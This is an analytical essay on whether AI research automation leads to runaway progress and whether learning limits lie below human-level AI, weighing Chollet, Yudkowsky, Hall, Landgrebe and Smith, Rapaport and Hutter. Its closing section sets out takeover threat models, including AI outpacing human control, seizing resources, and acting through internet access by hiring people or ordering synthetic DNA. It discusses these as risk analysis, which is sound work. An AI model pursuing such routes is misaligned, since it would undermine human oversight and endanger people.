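METR's findings persuaded Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately changed Davidson's estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating after that on a fixed supply of computing power. Extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of computing power cancels out any gain in labour. The shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation, but that automation would make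 it two to three times faster even if it doesn't.

### Which data would tell them apart

Scores for the next few generations of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, would help most in deciding among the three possibilities in the table, which differ by a factor of almost four in the year to October 2027. The tests would need harder tasks, because METR warns that Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many benchmarks.

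OpenAI's loss figures should also become more informative. If a backlog of human research caused the break, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if AI's help caused it, loss should keep falling as fast or faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve, so readers can compare when each company's progress changed. Neither curve measures the gains from reinforcement learning.

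Researchers can also count discoveries, a measure with no maximum score. An August 2026 study by METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, looked for an effect of language models in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A new model can cause a burst of discoveries by solving old problems that earlier models could not, as may have happened with the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October. The rate would have to stay high or keep climbing after the burst to be evidence of more than a one-off jump.

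Todd suggests watching the price of computing power too. It used to fall by around 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Prices should keep rising if the value of AI workers grows faster than the supply of chips, but ordinary demand for AI coding tools would also raise them.

None of these data separate AI's contribution from the growth in staff and computing power that companies pay for. Premise 4 depends on whether the acceleration would sustain itself without that growth. A company is unlikely to test this by no longer buying chips, but records of how much its algorithms improve for a given amount of computing power and labour could provide an estimate. Anthropic showed METR its estimates of algorithmic progress but did not allow METR to publish them.

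## Whether the ceiling lies below strong AI

Premise 5 is that the limit on learning machines lies below strong AI. The first four premises could be true even if this one is false, because proving that a limit exists does not establish how high it is. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) responds briefly to the claim that self-improvement is impossible, saying that such limits do not prevent dangerous AI if they lie above human ability. A defender of premise 5 therefore has to compare the limit with human ability.

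### Why the argument does not rule out people

People have inductive biases too. A newborn's brain already favours some patterns over others, and an adult's brain has finite memory and a finite working life. If such biases and limits were enough to keep a learner below the human level, people could not have reached that level either. Anyone who cites them against strong AI has to name something people have that machines can't get.

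In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky applies the same test to claims that machines can't become more capable than people. He asks why such an argument wouldn't also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. People have built rockets and walked on the Moon, which even the smartest chimpanzees haven't done.

One possible answer is that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to find the right biases. As with Raj's estimate, this rules out strong AI only if machines would have to repeat the search. Machines can learn from human text instead, and engineers can reach designs that evolution could not. Yudkowsky points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, yet people build skyscrapers and cars.

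Nobody knows how much a designer would have to build in. Hall quotes Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might write an adult mind in fifty years. That comes to about a billion digits. Turing preferred to program a child's mind and then teach it, hoping that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Hall thought this optimistic, since half a century of research had not produced a program that could learn and grow like a child. Today's language models are closer to Turing's plan, because most of their knowledge comes from training. But they need far more words than a child hears, which suggests that children start with useful biases that the models lack.

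### Chollet and Yudkowsky on bodies and culture

Human intelligence might also depend on a human body or on growing up in a human culture. François Chollet argued for both in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment and other people, so improving only the brain would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole production line to make more.

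Chollet suggested that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands that can grab and eyes on a moving head. Yudkowsky granted that the part of the brain that controls movement might be this specialised, but didn't see why it mattered. People learn to drive cars and fly planes, which their ancestors never did, and could presumably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

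He also distinguished a bias that a learner can never overcome from one that only slows it down. After 72 heads and 26 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a 73 percent chance. If the coin then starts to land heads only 7 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 13 percent after 1,000 more tosses and 8 percent after 10,000. Similarly, proving that an AI needs some experience to learn to control an unfamiliar body does not establish whether it would need three days or thirty years.

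To support his point about culture, Chollet cited feral children, who grow up without human contact and, he wrote, can no longer acquire language when they return. He added that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have heard a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that can draw on technology. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) also argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that comparing AI with one person's intelligence leaves out something essential about how human intelligence works.

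This seems right about people, but machines have access to much of human culture. Besides learning from human text, AI systems can use the same software and scientific papers as researchers. Humanity as a whole also had no teacher (as Yudkowsky put it, we didn't learn from aliens), so a group of learners can build a culture from scratch. But machines can't get from text what people have never written down, such as how a bolt feels when it is tight enough. This may be one reason time horizons for physical tasks such as making coffee have been so short.

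Chollet also argued that if brains alone determined what people can do, those with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for evolution to favour the parts strongly, so complex abilities must be common to nearly everyone. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so Yudkowsky considered the differences among people a poor guide to what another design could do.

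Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, which reinvented the strategy of Go on its own and then beat the best players, something no person could have done. He asked why anyone should assume a sharp difference between learning Go and learning to reason in general. But self-play suits Go unusually well, so this success does not show that a machine can learn general reasoning the same way.

Chollet's essay does not support premise 5. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long time, and denied only that this AI could create a better one by itself. Mind Matters (2018) sums up his forecast as linear growth. Results on his tests have not shown a lasting ceiling below human level. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0 percent and o3 only 1 to 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's test of combining familiar concepts in new ways, but according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2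 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

### Hall's debate over universal learning

A simple calculator can do only a few kinds of calculation, but any machine above a fairly modest level can run every program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. This property is called universality. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a system can improve itself without limit.

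The argument from animals is that every intelligent creature we know of reaches a ceiling. Crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens, but chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. People have a higher ceiling, but they may likewise be unable to build an artificial human mind. Children learn rapidly in well-defined phases and then settle into a stable understanding of the world, and no individual has ever shown runaway self-improvement.

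Hall countered this by pointing to the enormous difference between people and their nearest relatives. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 5 million years ago and still have almost the same genes. Yet there were only about 100,000 chimpanzees when Hall wrote, and about that many humans were born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains 10 percent larger than ours, but he reported that their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years and that they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Hall thought only a difference in kind could explain this, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would fit that description.

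A smaller difference could also explain it. If each generation makes ten discoveries and passes on 90 percent of what it knows, the number of known discoveries levels off at 100. At 99 percent it levels off at 1,000, and if each generation passes on everything, it grows without limit. Better language or memory could therefore have had huge effects without giving any individual an unlimited ability to learn. Hall also noted that one of his sources on Neanderthals was already well out of date.

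Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. Individual scientists take in knowledge slowly, run out of memory and die, but science as a whole seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. It has even overcome built-in intuitions, such as the sense that we stand on solid, unmoving ground. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argued, they can also build one that works like the scientific community. Universal learning would then require no more than human-level intelligence.

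A bound could exist even though none is visible, and Thorstad's figures on drug research suggest that discoveries can become very expensive long before they run out. The argument also assumes a machine that already equals a person, so it can't show that anyone will build one. It is relevant to premise 5 only if a group of AI systems can do what none of its members could do alone.

### Whether groups of AI systems inherit the argument

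Some of the advantages of a scientific community carry over to AI easily. AI systems can keep their results in shared files, and a company can copy a trained model instead of educating a new researcher for twenty years. AI systems may also combine their work better than people do. Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of players, who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that human groups waste much of their members' ability, presumably because speech is slow.

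Variety is harder to reproduce. Hall noted that innovation often depends on a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift when most geologists disagreed. If each of 1,000 scientists independently has a 1 percent chance of seeing what is wrong with an accepted theory, the chance that at least one sees it is 99.996 percent. But 1,000 copies of a model that always succeed or fail together have the same 1 percent chance as a single copy.

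Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also doubts that adding individuals is enough. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects, but it isn't obvious how far this pattern continues as a group grows. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

For a group of AI systems to surpass its members the way science surpasses individual scientists, the members must therefore differ enough to correct one another, or something outside the group must expose their mistakes. The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked in a field where a proof checker can expose mistakes. In a field without such a check, a large group of similar models might agree on the same error.

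Each AI in a community may also have to be capable enough on its own. Hall wrote that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. The evidence for such a threshold is thin because, as Hall acknowledged, IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He concluded that a takeoff would be slower than people had imagined, because it would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

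### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Nobody in this debate defends premise 5 more directly than Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that engineers will never build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. Slightly simplified, their argument has four steps:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
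2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

In a complex system, many causes interact and what happens next can depend on a long history, so averages over past behaviour are an unreliable guide to the future. For example, every conversation has its own context, so no collection of past conversations is a representative sample of future ones. Landgrebe and Smith compare strong AI to a perpetual motion machine and say that faster computers won't help, because the obstacle is mathematical. They also conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible, because a self-improving AI would need people's help at first, and they think only strong AI could persuade people to give it.

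Landgrebe and Smith answer the objection from human existence by arguing that a brain works without anyone having a model of it, whereas a computer can only run mathematical models. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but because of this difference they reject the view that the mind is a form of computation, which even the Ingenia theorem assumes.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that *current* mathematics can't model complex systems perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Turing derived a contradiction from assuming that such an algorithm exists, but they offer no similar argument about brains. They rely partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say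 ruled out the necessary mathematical breakthrough. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also argues that a perfect model may be unnecessary. In his terms, a program simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also follows the same steps. Two programs that sort lists by different methods simulate each other without emulating each other. Human abilities vary, so strong AI only has to perform within the human range, by whatever method. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and a system that tried to take every detail into account might never act. Human drivers can't predict traffic exactly, and a self-driving car only has to be about as safe as they are.

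Landgrebe and Smith reject approximate models because the models' errors grow exponentially. This growth seriously limits prediction, which is why detailed weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks. But a weather model can still produce realistic weather after its forecast has diverged from the actual weather. Similarly, an AI in a conversation has to give a suitable reply and doesn't need to predict what one particular person would say.

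The first step of the argument has held up worst. AlphaGo plays Go superbly without a model of anyone's brain, although Landgrebe and Smith say its method works only in confined settings with fixed rules. They also call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for strong AI. Rapaport quotes them as saying it was impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models now converse well on almost every subject without emulating a brain, though they sometimes respond inappropriately, as people do.

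### How much room there is above people

Even if machines can equal people, they might have little room to go further. Hutter formally measures intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, from 0 to 1, is its average performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence on this measure has an upper bound. No computer can run AIXI, but programs could get closer and closer to its score.

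In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, this bound would be easy to reach. Once you know a strategy that never loses, more intelligence won't improve your play. In a richer world, whether progress towards the bound looks like an explosion depends on the scale. If an agent's score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, its gains are getting smaller. But if you measure intelligence as 1/(1 − score), the same agent goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, at least for chess, but notes that a tiny advantage can still decide a contest, as split seconds do in sport.

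He sees no good reason to think that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and the difference isn't just speed. He can't rule it out, though. If people were near the limit, advanced AI would differ from them mainly in its speed and the information available to it, and they could follow what it did by watching a recording in slow motion.

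Chollet has more recently described intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", roughly meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where at some point further work hardly matters. The blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes this comparison and rejects it. Even if Chollet is right, the room for improvement depends on how close people already are to the bound. An AI could be at most 11 percent more efficient than people if they learn at 90 percent of the best possible efficiency, but up to 100 times as efficient if they learn at 1 percent. Speed and memory are separate from this ratio, so an AI could also outperform people by thinking faster and remembering more.

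There may be no single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman abilities in others. Goldfeder and colleagues question whether people are truly general. If there is no single scale, Premise 5 becomes a set of separate claims about different abilities, already false for Go but possibly true for choosing which research to pursue. Since strong AI has to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, low ceilings on a few important abilities could keep a machine from qualifying, however well it did at the rest.

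### What a catastrophe would require

Writers on AI risk often reply that AI can be dangerous without being unlimited. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *AI Risk Skepticism* that finite abilities vastly above the human level are dangerous enough. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming that anything limited is safe "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but still deadly. This is a good answer to the objection that growth must end somewhere, but it doesn't answer premise 5, because if the ceiling lies below the human level, no AI will be vastly above that level.

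But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that an AI with limited or narrow abilities can do great harm, which could be true even if premise 5 is. Different catastrophes require different abilities:

| How the catastrophe happens | Does it require strong AI? | Does it require runaway growth? |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse an AI that is very good at one dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen | No | No |
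| A growing population of AI systems takes resources that people need | Probably | No |
| An AI improves itself so fast that people lose control before they can react | Yes | Yes |

Hutter describes a version of the second case in which machines, which he assumes are already more intelligent than people, turn more and more matter into computers. Each computer is only as efficient as the last, so the danger comes from the number of computers and does not require intelligence to keep rising. Hall attributes the worry about sudden self-improvement to Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom.

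An AI would also need a way to act. Yampolskiy points out that it could do so without a body, because internet access is enough to hire people, spend digital money, control connected devices or order synthetic DNA. Something would also have to direct it towards harm. Landgrebe and Smith cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that no law turns intelligent agents into ruthless megalomaniacs. Yampolskiy answers that somebody could build a malicious AI on purpose.

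A ceiling below the human level would make people safer, because they would remain better than AI at some important tasks and could use AI in their own defence. Yampolskiy notes that the resources humans have are often enough to stop malicious people, but that a more capable AI would be harder to defeat.

Runaway growth matters mostly because it reduces the time people have to respond. Suppose an AI's skill at breaking into computer systems is already worrying and would become catastrophic after three more doublings. If the skill doubles once a year, people have three years to improve their defences. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they have 21 months. If the skill doubles every month without speeding up, they have three months. Fast, steady growth can therefore leave less warning than runaway growth that starts slowly.
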